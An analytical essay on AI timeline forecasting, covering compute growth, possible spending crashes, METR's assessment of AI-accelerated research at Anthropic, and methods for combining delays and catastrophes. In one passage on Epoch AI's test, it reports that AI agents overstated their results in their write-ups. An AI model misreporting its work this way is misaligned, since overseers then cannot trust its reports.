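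The Financial Times and the University of Chicago's Booth School asked macroeconomists about the next American recession in a survey released in December 2026. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the most common answer for when it would start was 2029 or later, and that the likely cause was a collapse in AI spending. The forecast about the cause is conditional on a recession, so it doesn't give the chance that AI spending will collapse. If, for example, a recession had a 30% chance of starting before transformative AI arrived, and a collapse in AI spending had a 60% chance of being the cause, the chance of a recession caused by such a collapse would be 18%. The chance of a fall in AI spending would be higher because, as Redwood notes, a fall in investment has usually not been enough by itself to cause a recession.

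### What a crash would do to compute

In a crash, companies would cancel orders, but the chips they had already installed would keep working. If a data centre's owner went bankrupt, lenders could sell it or rent it out, and AI researchers might find compute cheaper than before. A war that destroyed data centres would reduce the available compute more than a crash would.

A moderate fall in spending would not necessarily reduce the amount of new compute. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, by the 2024 study's estimate, so it rises about 1.4-fold each year. If spending fell by 10%, companies would still add 0.9 × 1.41 = 1.27 times as much compute as they did the year before. The amount added would shrink only if spending fell by more than 29%.

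The table shows how different changes in spending would affect total compute. It assumes that no chips wear out and that the total grew 2.5-fold in the previous year, which means 60% of the computing power was new.

| Spending compared with the previous year | New compute compared with the previous year | Growth in total compute |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 2.8 times | 2.7-fold |
| Rises by 25% | 1.8 times | 2.1-fold |
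| Falls by 10% | 1.3 times | 1.8-fold |
| Falls by half | 0.7 times | 1.4-fold |
| Falls by 90% | 0.1 times | 1.1-fold |

The first two rows describe the recent past and the near future. Spending doubled in 2026, and would grow 25% in 2027 if it rose from $800 billion to $1 trillion. Recent growth in compute has therefore depended on spending doubling, and it will slow even without a crash unless spending grows by much more than 25%. Spending might grow that much, since Econbrowser puts the companies' current plans at $500 billion above the 2026 level. If the whole increase came in 2027, new compute would be about 2.3 times that of the year before.

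A long slump would do more damage than one bad year. Chips age and need replacing, and manufacturers that expect few orders stop building factories. Since a chip factory takes years to build, a chip shortage could last well after investors regained confidence.

### A slower rate and a ceiling

A shortage can slow the growth of compute or stop it, and these have very different effects on a forecast. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, at about 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year instead of fourfold. Compute would keep growing, but progress that took six years would then take 20 to 25.

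The next table compares four rates. The second column starts from the 8 × 10^27 FLOP that Colossus 2 could perform in September 2026. The last two columns estimate how long AI would take to get from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, using Li Gan's model, in which research speed rises with the square root of compute.

| Growth in compute per year | One site can train a 2 × 10^29 FLOP model | Months to TED-AI, if 18 at fourfold growth | Months to TED-AI, if 36 at fourfold growth |
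|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | Early 2029 | 18 | 36 |
| 2.5-fold, the recent growth in chip sales | Early 2030 | 21 | 45 |
| 1.4-fold, if spending stays flat | 2036 | 26 | 71 |
| None | Never | 32 | 121 |

Flat spending, like a wartime chip shortage, delays TED-AI much more if it was already far off. It adds eight months to a step that would have taken 18 months, but almost three years to one that would have taken three years.

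In the bottom row, compute is capped, but TED-AI still arrives because researchers in Gan's model keep finding better methods with a fixed stock of chips. Suppose new methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A company with a tenth of the compute it needed would then reach that ability about two years late. If new methods cut it by only one-third each year, the company would be almost six years late.

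Better methods can help only so much, for two reasons. First, some savings can happen only once or twice. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers halves the energy needed, and 4-bit numbers might halve it again, but developers can't keep halving the number of bits. They also can't keep making training runs longer, because after about a year the methods they started with would be out of date. Second, finding new methods takes experiments, which also need compute. Gan's model allows for this, but it assumes that there are always more improvements to find.

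### Enough compute to run AI

Most of these estimates concern training. If transformative AI means AI that changes the economy, companies also need enough compute to run it for hundreds of millions of jobs, which could become a tighter limit than the compute needed for training. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

Supply is growing quickly too. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work. Much of the difference came from newer chips that suit this work better. At 4.6-fold growth a year, capacity would multiply by about 450 in four years. If the gains from better-suited chips ran out and growth fell to 2.5-fold a year, it would multiply by about 40.

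Some economists in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* argued that energy, chips and construction times limit how fast AI could make the economy grow. Power plants and robot factories take years to build, and businesses take time to adopt new tools. A company could therefore have TED-AI in its data centres years before there was enough capacity for it to do most of the world's work.

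## Whether current AI methods will stop improving

AI development could also stall if its methods stopped improving, even with plenty of chips, power and money. Developers now train a large neural network to predict text, improve it by reinforcement learning, let it reason for longer before answering, and give it software for carrying out long tasks. In March 2025 Todd argued that all four techniques would keep working through 2028, and as of October 2026 they were still working. Forecasters who doubt that this will last can include their doubt in a model in two main ways.

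### Two ways to model the doubt

A forecaster can assign some probability to current methods never being enough, however much compute they get. Alternatively, the forecaster can use a wide range for the compute required, so that if current methods are weak, transformative AI arrives late rather than never. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, does both.

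Cotra asked how much compute training a transformative model would take with 2020 methods. Nobody could measure this, so she took six estimates from biology and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What training would have to match | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's calculations from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
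| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the calculations by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | Present methods do not suffice | 10% |

The first and last anchors are easy to calculate. Cotra put the brain at about 10^15 calculations a second, far below the estimate that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders later used. A person reaches 10^9 seconds of age at about 32, so a lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP. Evolution takes about 10^41, or 10^25 calculations a second for 10^16 seconds. For the three horizon anchors, the formula is:

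training FLOP = calculations per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

Cotra then estimated what a developer could afford each year, which is the largest budget multiplied by the calculations that a dollar buys. Better algorithms also halved the requirement every two or three years. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the sum, over the six anchors, of:

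weight × chance that the FLOP required is no more than the FLOP affordable

The six weights add up to 90%, so the result cannot exceed 90%. Cotra's median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

In a forecast, a wide range of compute requirements allows for long delays, while the reserved 10% covers the case where no amount of growth is enough. Suppose that transformative AI needed 10^41 FLOP and that algorithms never improved. If the largest training run grew fourfold a year from the 8 × 10^27 FLOP that one site could manage in September 2026, it would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 2048. At 1.4-fold growth, it would take until about 2116.

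Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, ignored compute requirements in the basic version of *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021). He asked how long people had been trying to build AGI without success, and counted each year since the field began in 1956 as a trial. If the first trial has a chance *p* of success, the chance on the next trial after *n* failures is:

1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

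With *p* = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule for an event that has never happened. Davidson thought 1/2 was far too high for AGI and used 1/300 as a central value, based on the record of other ambitious research goals. After 64 failures by the end of 2020, that gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. He got higher figures when he counted growth in research effort or compute as trials, because both had grown quickly. His overall estimate was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%, and it included an initial probability of about 10% that AGI is impossible.

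Years without AGI should raise a forecaster's probability that the methods can't work, and raise it more if the forecaster expected AGI soon. With Davidson's 1/300 chance of success per year, 64 years without AGI raise that probability from 10% to only 12%, because success in that time was unlikely even if the methods could work. Someone who gave working methods a 50% chance of producing AGI by 2030 would have to raise the same 10% to 18% if 2030 passed without it.

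### What experts expected and what models did

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a panel report that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The answer implies less pessimism about AI than it seems to. The question had no deadline, and someone who chose "unlikely" might still have given scaling a 30% chance. It also did not cover whether researchers would find better approaches. Models that reason at length before answering were then only a few months old. A respondent could have been right that bigger text predictors would never be enough, even if adding new techniques to them later produced AGI.

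The evidence was mixed for some months afterwards. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's without a very large jump in ability. He judged progress by METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. This horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically but about every 135 days in 2025, so progress was roughly 50% faster.

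Later measurements show a clearer acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of ability and tested how well each predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. A 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. It also includes a scenario in which this burst is temporary and the doubling time lengthens to seven months by the end of 2026. In a year, the horizon would grow about 11-fold at the faster rate and 3.3-fold at the slower one.

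Critics dispute how much these measures show. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that only seven of the 170 tasks behind the time horizon were complex AI research tasks, while 66 were single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less. The newsletter Understanding AI adds that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its ability. The apparent acceleration might therefore be a statistical artefact. Most of the tasks are also self-contained and easy to check, unlike much human work.

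Some sceptics doubt current AI methods. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they don't learn how the physical world works. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought AGI was further off than many in the industry believed, mainly because models couldn't learn on the job as employees do. By November 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Patel expected superintelligence by 2030.

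### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the current pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

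The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that merges many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 might mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise.

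Unreleased models make the acceleration easier to see. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in pace, but that the scores of internal models rule out that reading.

METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Most of AI's contribution still comes from helping people. METR understood that models could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training on their own.

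Outsiders can't check the central judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's own figures are consistent with it, but they aren't independent of METR's, since both rest on Anthropic's data. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "not yet by a factor of 2", but the private version of that document gave a central estimate just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

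### Extrapolating from the doubling

The AI Futures Project took METR's estimate to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Taking 80% of the doubling on a multiplicative scale gives nearly the same figure, 2^0.8 = 1.74. If the true acceleration were the 1.4 that METR got from all developers' models, the same calculation would give only 1.3.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive.

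| Method | What it extends or assumes | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing experiments keeps rising at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation keeps shifting | Late 2027 |
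| Uplift per index point | Each further point on Epoch AI's index brings a larger speed-up than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | AI research speeds itself up without needing more compute | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The group's full model, using only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent forecasts would be, because most of them use the same recent data from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues also note that staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and that most of the simple extrapolations leave out the further speed-up from automation, which could make their dates too late. The group published quickly and warned of possible errors in the modelling.

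A deeper problem is that filtering keeps only the simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, an outcome that even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance in August. That is the right procedure if the model was sound and an unlikely event happened. But if the model was wrong about how AI research works, the remaining simulations may match November for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to 2027. The group looked for such a mistake and reached no strong conclusion. When it also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, SAR came later.

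The group's earlier methods were just as sensitive to judgements that nobody can yet check. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he was impressed by a single new model. In August Lifland and colleagues preferred a method based on coding uplift *U*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that *U* − 1 doubles at a steady rate:

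months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((*U* required − 1) / (*U* now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months. With these values, the formula gives 21 months, or May 2028. The result is more than 44 months if the current uplift is 1.04, which he treated as a rough lower bound, and five months if it is 10.

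Estimates of the current uplift vary by about that much. A METR study published in February 2026 measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April gave an average estimate of 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI was very unlikely to be as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff put the speed-up at about 12. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

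METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers firmer evidence about recent change, though it reports a small pilot with a single, well-specified task. METR gave researchers eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned each of them Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

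### Testing AI as a researcher

SAR would have to find new methods as well as help people carry out their own ideas. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) by asking agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and they overstated their results in their write-ups.

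These are poor results for models that were supposed to be close to replacing researchers. But the test covered one technique and compared the models with a successful paper. Most human researchers, given the same budget and told to match a good paper they hadn't read, would probably fail too. A human control group would show how much of the shortfall is specific to AI.

A model that fails this test could still help researchers a great deal. It might be very good at choosing the next experiment for a problem someone else has set, but poor at thinking of new techniques. That would fit METR's account of Anthropic, where AI mostly helps people with their research. If new ideas still require people, AI could keep speeding up research for years without reaching SAR.

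### Whether experiments will run short of compute

AI can supply almost unlimited research labour, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much extra labour a doubling of progress implies. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from larger training runs. If the two contributed equally and only methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. If methods contributed two-thirds, the figure would be 2.5 times.

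Cotra then assumes, much as in Gan's model, that the speed of research depends on the square root of labour multiplied by experimental compute. To make methods improve two to three times as fast, labour has to grow four- to ninefold. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes even more labour. Cotra estimates a labour uplift of about 10, close to what Anthropic's staff reported. The match is suggestive, but it depends on the square-root assumption.

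Some economists think labour replaces compute much less easily than that. They measure how easily one replaces the other with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 for Cotra's square root and 0 if extra labour is useless without extra compute. The table shows the speed of research if labour grows and experimental compute stays on its old trend, with both inputs equally important at the start.

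| Elasticity | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.67 | 2.3 times | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |

If methods are now improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast because of extra labour, the bottom two rows must be wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly concludes that the doubling rules out the strong bottlenecks he had seen economists defend, but not a bottleneck that appears later. The second row is consistent with what has happened so far, even though it limits the speed-up to four times the old speed. The third row is also possible if METR's estimate is too high, because an overall acceleration of 1.3 would require methods to improve only about 1.6 times as fast, assuming the two sources of progress were equal.

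METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. This suggests that labour was scarcer than chips until recently, but more experiments now have to share the same chips.

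Better research taste would ease a shortage of compute. If AI chose experiments so well that a company learned twice as much from the same compute, research would be about 1.4 times as fast under the square-root rule. But a technique can work in small experiments and fail in a full-sized model, and Davidson notes that some techniques may be useful only at a larger scale. Testing such techniques would still require large experiments, however well researchers chose the small ones.

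### Slow adoption

Other sceptics accept that the models are improving but doubt that this will matter soon. The best-known case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because people and institutions change slowly and safety concerns limit its use wherever mistakes could do serious harm. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

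Tests on ordinary jobs give this view some support. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of ability. An employer who has seen results like these has good reason to wait before giving such work to AI, even if the models score well on benchmarks.

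The argument is much weaker for AI research, because an AI company doesn't have to persuade anyone else to use its models. Anthropic's engineers changed how they work within about a year. So slow adoption elsewhere would hardly delay SAR or TED-AI. A much more capable AI might also be easier to adopt, since it would need less supervision and less redesign of the work around it.

### What a real limit would look like

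Davidson describes a feedback loop in which better models provide more research labour, which increases total research effort, which in turn produces better models. A limit could appear at any of these steps, and the evidence it left would depend on the step.

If better models stopped providing more labour, trials like METR's would find that each new model helped researchers no more than the last, while benchmark scores kept rising. Epoch AI's test would also keep giving low scores, even with newer models and newly published techniques.

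If compute for experiments were the limit, overall progress would not speed up even as researchers kept getting faster. Suppose labour uplift at Anthropic rose from 10 to 100. With an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 1, methods would improve about three times as fast as they do now, but with 0.5 they would barely speed up.

The same pattern could mean that ideas were running out. A company could test this by giving some of its teams much more experimental compute. If they soon made more progress, compute was the limit. If they didn't, the methods were probably close to exhausted, and that would be the best evidence for the share of probability that Cotra reserved.

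Outsiders could easily mistake a slowdown with other causes for a limit of current methods. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, and an index made of benchmarks that models have nearly solved will flatten even if the models keep improving. Companies may also keep their best models to themselves. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining and its 14-day wait before using new models for research could also slow the rise in scores in 2027, and public scores alone would not show whether the cause was the methods or the company's decision.

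## Putting the three constraints into one forecast

A forecaster can't simply add up separate estimates for treaties, catastrophes and technical limits, because a constraint matters only if it comes before transformative AI, and two constraints can overlap or affect each other. How to combine the estimates depends first on whether each constraint would stop transformative AI or only delay it.

### Constraints that stop AI

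For a constraint that stops AI, the forecaster takes each possible arrival year and multiplies its probability by the chance that nothing has stopped AI by then. The forecaster also reserves a share for the possibility that current methods are never enough, as Cotra did with 10%:

chance of arrival by year *T* = (1 − *r*) × the sum, over every year *t* up to *T*, of *f*(*t*) × *S*(*t*)

Here *r* is the reserved share, *f*(*t*) is the chance that AI arrives in year *t* if the methods work and nothing interferes, and *S*(*t*) is the chance that nothing has stopped it by then. With a constant hazard rate *h*, *S* after *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*.

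In an invented example, a forecaster thinks that AI is equally likely to arrive at the end of 2028, 2034 or 2050, and that from the start of 2027 there is a 2% chance each year of a catastrophe that stops it for good.

| Arrival if nothing interferes | Chance | Chance that nothing has stopped it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 33.3% | 96.0% | 32.0% |
| End of 2034 | 33.3% | 85.1% | 28.4% |
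| End of 2050 | 33.3% | 61.6% | 20.5% |

The products add up to 80.9%. Reserving 10% for methods that never suffice lowers this to 72.8%. A common mistake is to multiply the whole forecast by the chance of getting to 2050 without a catastrophe. This gives 55.4%, which is too low because a war in 2045 can't stop AI that arrived in 2028. The chain for 2043 did use a single probability for each danger, but it was based on the expectation that any AGI would come near the end of the period, so the error was small.

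The reserved share depends on the milestone. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) discusses METR's finding that AI research at Anthropic has sped up, and argues that people with long timelines usually doubt the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to TED-AI, which may require data from fields outside AI research. METR's report has no evidence about that step. Suppose a forecaster had reserved 4% for a stall before SAR and 6% for a stall between SAR and TED-AI. Proof that SAR was coming would remove the 4% and raise the 6% to 6.25%.

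### Constraints that delay AI

A treaty or a temporary pause needs a different calculation, which adds a random delay to a random arrival date. If *F*(*t*) is the chance that AI would arrive by date *t* without the constraint, and *g*(*d*) is the chance of a delay of length *d*, then:

chance of arrival by date *T* = the sum, over every possible delay *d*, of *g*(*d*) × *F*(*T* − *d*)

Oscar used this method to add the Swift Centre panel's delays, which had a mean of about eight months and a median of about four, to the AI Futures Project's dates for TED-AI. The median date for TED-AI became seven to nine months later, depending on whose forecast Oscar started from. By Oscar's rough figures, the chance that TED-AI will not have arrived by the end of 2028 rose from about 20% to about 40%.

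A simplified version gives similar results. Take a 50% chance that TED-AI would otherwise arrive in 2027, the middle of the 35–65% range from Lifland and colleagues, and a 30% chance that it would arrive in 2028, with the probability spread evenly over each year. That leaves 20% for later dates. Three delays can stand in for the panel's full range:

| Delay | Chance of this delay | To arrive by the end of 2028, TED-AI must otherwise have come by | Chance that it misses |
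|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% | End of October 2028 | 25% |
| 7 months | 31% | End of May 2028 | 37.5% |
| 25 months | 19% | End of November 2026 | 100% |

Weighting the last column by the chance of each delay gives a 43% chance of no TED-AI by the end of 2028. About two-thirds of the rise from 20% comes from the longest delay, even though it has only a 19% chance of happening. The result therefore depends heavily on how long a long delay would last, which the panel disagreed about most. If the long delays averaged 18 months instead of 25, that 43% chance would fall to 38%.

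The starting forecast also matters. Mowshowitz would find it surprising "but not shocking" if, with no slowdown, nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. A forecaster with more such doubts might give TED-AI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 35% chance of arriving in 2028. The same delays would then raise the chance of no TED-AI by the end of 2028 from 40% to 61%. The increase in percentage points is about the same as before, but the chance grows by half instead of doubling.

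### Why the median moves by more than the median delay

In the simplified version, the median date moves back almost nine months, from the end of 2027 to the middle of September 2028, although half of the delays last only two months. In the 19% of cases with a 25-month delay, TED-AI arrives in February 2029 at the earliest. For it to have arrived in half of all cases before then, it must have arrived in 62% of the other cases, which takes until September 2028.

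A delay always moves the mean date by the mean delay, but it doesn't always move the median date by the median delay. How far the median moves depends on the shape of the starting forecast. Suppose delays of 0, 4 and 20 months are equally likely, which again gives a median of four months and a mean of eight.

| Starting forecast | How far the median date moves |
|---|---|
| The date is certain | 4 months |
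| Every month in a five-year period is equally likely | 8 months |
| The chance is the same each month until AI arrives, with a median 18 months away | 9.5 months |

The median moves furthest in the last row because the early months have the most probability, and replacing what is lost there takes a larger number of later months, which each have less. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also have long tails of late dates, which may be why some of Oscar's results exceed the mean delay.

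The same problem affects models with many uncertain inputs. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* warns that setting every input to its median sometimes gives a significantly different date from the median of the model's simulations. Forecasters therefore need to combine whole distributions and take the median at the end.

Oscar had the group's full distributions only from August, before its timelines became much shorter. The calculation shifts each August distribution to match the forecaster's November median and November probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027, so the probabilities for 2029 and later still depend partly on the shape of the August distribution.

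### When a constraint slows the rate of progress

A shortage of chips or money fits neither method well, because it slows progress for as long as it lasts. If progress runs at a fraction *v* of its normal speed from date *s*, AI that would have arrived at a later date *A* arrives instead at:

*s* + (*A* − *s*) / *v*

If the pace of progress halves at the start of 2028, for example, AI due in July 2028 arrives six months late, while AI due in January 2031 arrives three years late.

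The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce*, argues that the yearly chance of transformative AI would fall if growth in compute slowed. Nobody knows how much compute AI needs, but developers have been increasing compute about four times as fast as they did for most of the field's history. They therefore try more of the possible amounts each year, which raises each year's chance of success. A halt would only move the forecast later if growth was just as fast afterwards, but a halt that also ended the investment boom would spread the forecast over more years.

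### Adding a catastrophe

All three kinds of constraint can go into one formula:

chance of arrival by date *T* = (1 − *r*) × the sum, over all *t* and *d* with *t* + *d* no later than *T*, of *f*(*t*) × *g*(*d*) × *S*(*t* + *d*)

*S* now applies to the delayed date, because a catastrophe can also strike during the delay.

To illustrate, we can start with the simplified forecast, including the panel's delays, and add an invented 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe that stops AI. With the delays, TED-AI has a 27% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 30% chance in 2028. The chance of no catastrophe is about 99% by the middle of 2027 and 97% by the middle of 2028. Multiplying each year's chance of arrival by the matching figure raises the chance of no TED-AI by the end of 2028 from 43% to 44%. We don't set aside extra probability for methods that fail, because the starting 20% for late dates already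 leaves room for that.

The chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2028 is 4%, so simple addition would have given 47%. That is too high, because it includes catastrophes that come after TED-AI and those in cases where TED-AI would have missed the date anyway.

Even if pacing and catastrophes don't cause each other, pacing makes it more likely that a catastrophe comes before transformative AI. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 2%, an average delay of eight months raises that chance by about 1.3 percentage points.

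### When the date affects the chance of a slowdown

Oscar's calculation treats pacing as equally likely however soon TED-AI would arrive. In practice short timelines leave less time for laws but cause more alarm, and Oscar expects the lack of time to matter more.

A longer timeline leaves more possible routes to a slowdown. Besides voluntary action by the companies, Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, considers two routes that could work within 6 to 12 months: a law or executive order in California, and federal action. Jurkovic recommends the federal route only if a major incident, roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in, occurs in the next six months. A forecaster who expects TED-AI in 2031 can also factor in a presidential election and several sessions of Congress before then.

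The next table keeps the average chance of a 25-month delay at 19% and the starting forecast at 50% for 2027, 30% for 2028 and 20% for later. Only the link between the date and the chance of a delay changes. The individual figures are invented.

| Assumption | Chance of a long delay if TED-AI is due in 2027 | If due in 2028 | If due later | Cases that the long delay pushes past the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
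| The date makes no difference | 19% | 19% | 19% | 15.2% |
| Lack of time matters more | 10% | 22% | 37% | 11.6% |
| Alarm matters more | 25% | 15% | 10% | 17.0% |

Assuming independence overstates the effect of pacing by 3.6 points if lack of time matters more, because many of the delays then fall on AI that would have been late anyway. It understates the effect by 1.8 points if alarm matters more. If Oscar is right that lack of time matters more, the rise to 40% is probably somewhat too large.

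### When constraints affect each other

Constraints can make one another more or less likely. A shortage of chips would make a treaty easier to verify, because inspectors would have fewer chips to trace. But the shortage would also slow AI down, which could persuade governments that they didn't need a treaty.

| Effect of a shortage on the treaty | Chance of a treaty if there is a shortage | Chance of both | Chance of at least one |
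|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% | 36% |
| Easier verification matters more | 35% | 7% | 33% |
| The weaker case for a treaty matters more | 5% | 1% | 39% |

A forecaster who wrongly assumes the constraints are independent will overestimate the chance of some delay if they tend to occur together, and underestimate it if they tend to occur apart. These errors are reversed for very long delays. If each constraint adds a year of delay, a two-year delay has a 4% chance under independence but 7% in the second row.

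However, the delays may overlap. A treaty that caps research compute adds little delay if companies couldn't have bought the chips anyway. In such cases, it is better to count only the longer of the two delays than to add them.

An American law to slow AI and a deal with China are probably correlated. According to Lifland, making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require international coordination. *Fresh Frier's Shortform* (Fresh Frier, 2026), a pseudonymous online post, argues that an American ban on self-improving AIs would make a slowdown agreement with China a priority for both US parties. If the law had a 40% chance, the deal had a 10% chance, and the two were independent, the chance of both would be 4%. If every deal followed an American law, the chance of both would be 10%, and a delay of several years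 would be two and a half times as likely.

War affects several constraints at once. An invasion of Taiwan would cut the supply of chips and probably end any talks on a treaty, whereas a shortage caused by slow factory construction would leave diplomats free to negotiate. A forecaster therefore needs to know what caused a shortage before deciding whether it makes a treaty more likely.

The risk of war also depends on progress in AI, because a country about to fall behind might attack its rival's projects first. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* uses a comparison with nuclear weapons to argue that the leading country has a reason to strike too, because its advantage will not last. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* reports that players in the project's war games sometimes invade Taiwan, and that a few games end in a world war. We can't estimate a probability from these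 games, but they are a reason to raise the yearly risk of war in forecasts where AI advances quickly.

Oscar points out that more dangerous worlds will tend to have more serious incidents, or warning shots, and these lead to more pacing. A forecaster who ignores this will be too pessimistic about the overall risk. For example, suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 40% chance of disaster, or fairly safe, with a 10% chance. Suppose also that pacing halves the risk. If pacing has a 19% chance in both cases, the overall risk is 22.6%. If incidents raise that chance to 30% in the dangerous case and their absence lowers it to 8% in the safe one, the average chance of pacing is still 19%, but the overall risk falls to 21.8%.

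A simulation can include all of these links if it draws events in the order they would happen. It might first draw a date for TED-AI without disruption, then decide whether a serious incident comes before that date. The chance that the United States acts would be higher after an incident, the chance of a deal with China would be higher after American action, and the length of the delay would depend on the deal. Repeating this thousands of times gives an all-things-considered forecast. But somebody still has to choose the strength of each link, and the panel's pooled figures aren't enough to determine those strengths, because many combinations would produce the same 19%.

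### Counting each constraint once

Before adding a constraint, a forecaster should check whether the starting forecast already includes it. One test is whether the forecast date would be earlier if that constraint were impossible.

If the pacing built into the November dates already covers one month of every delay in the panel's forecast, each delay should be a month shorter. In the simplified version, this lowers the chance of no TED-AI by the end of 2028 from 43% to 41%.

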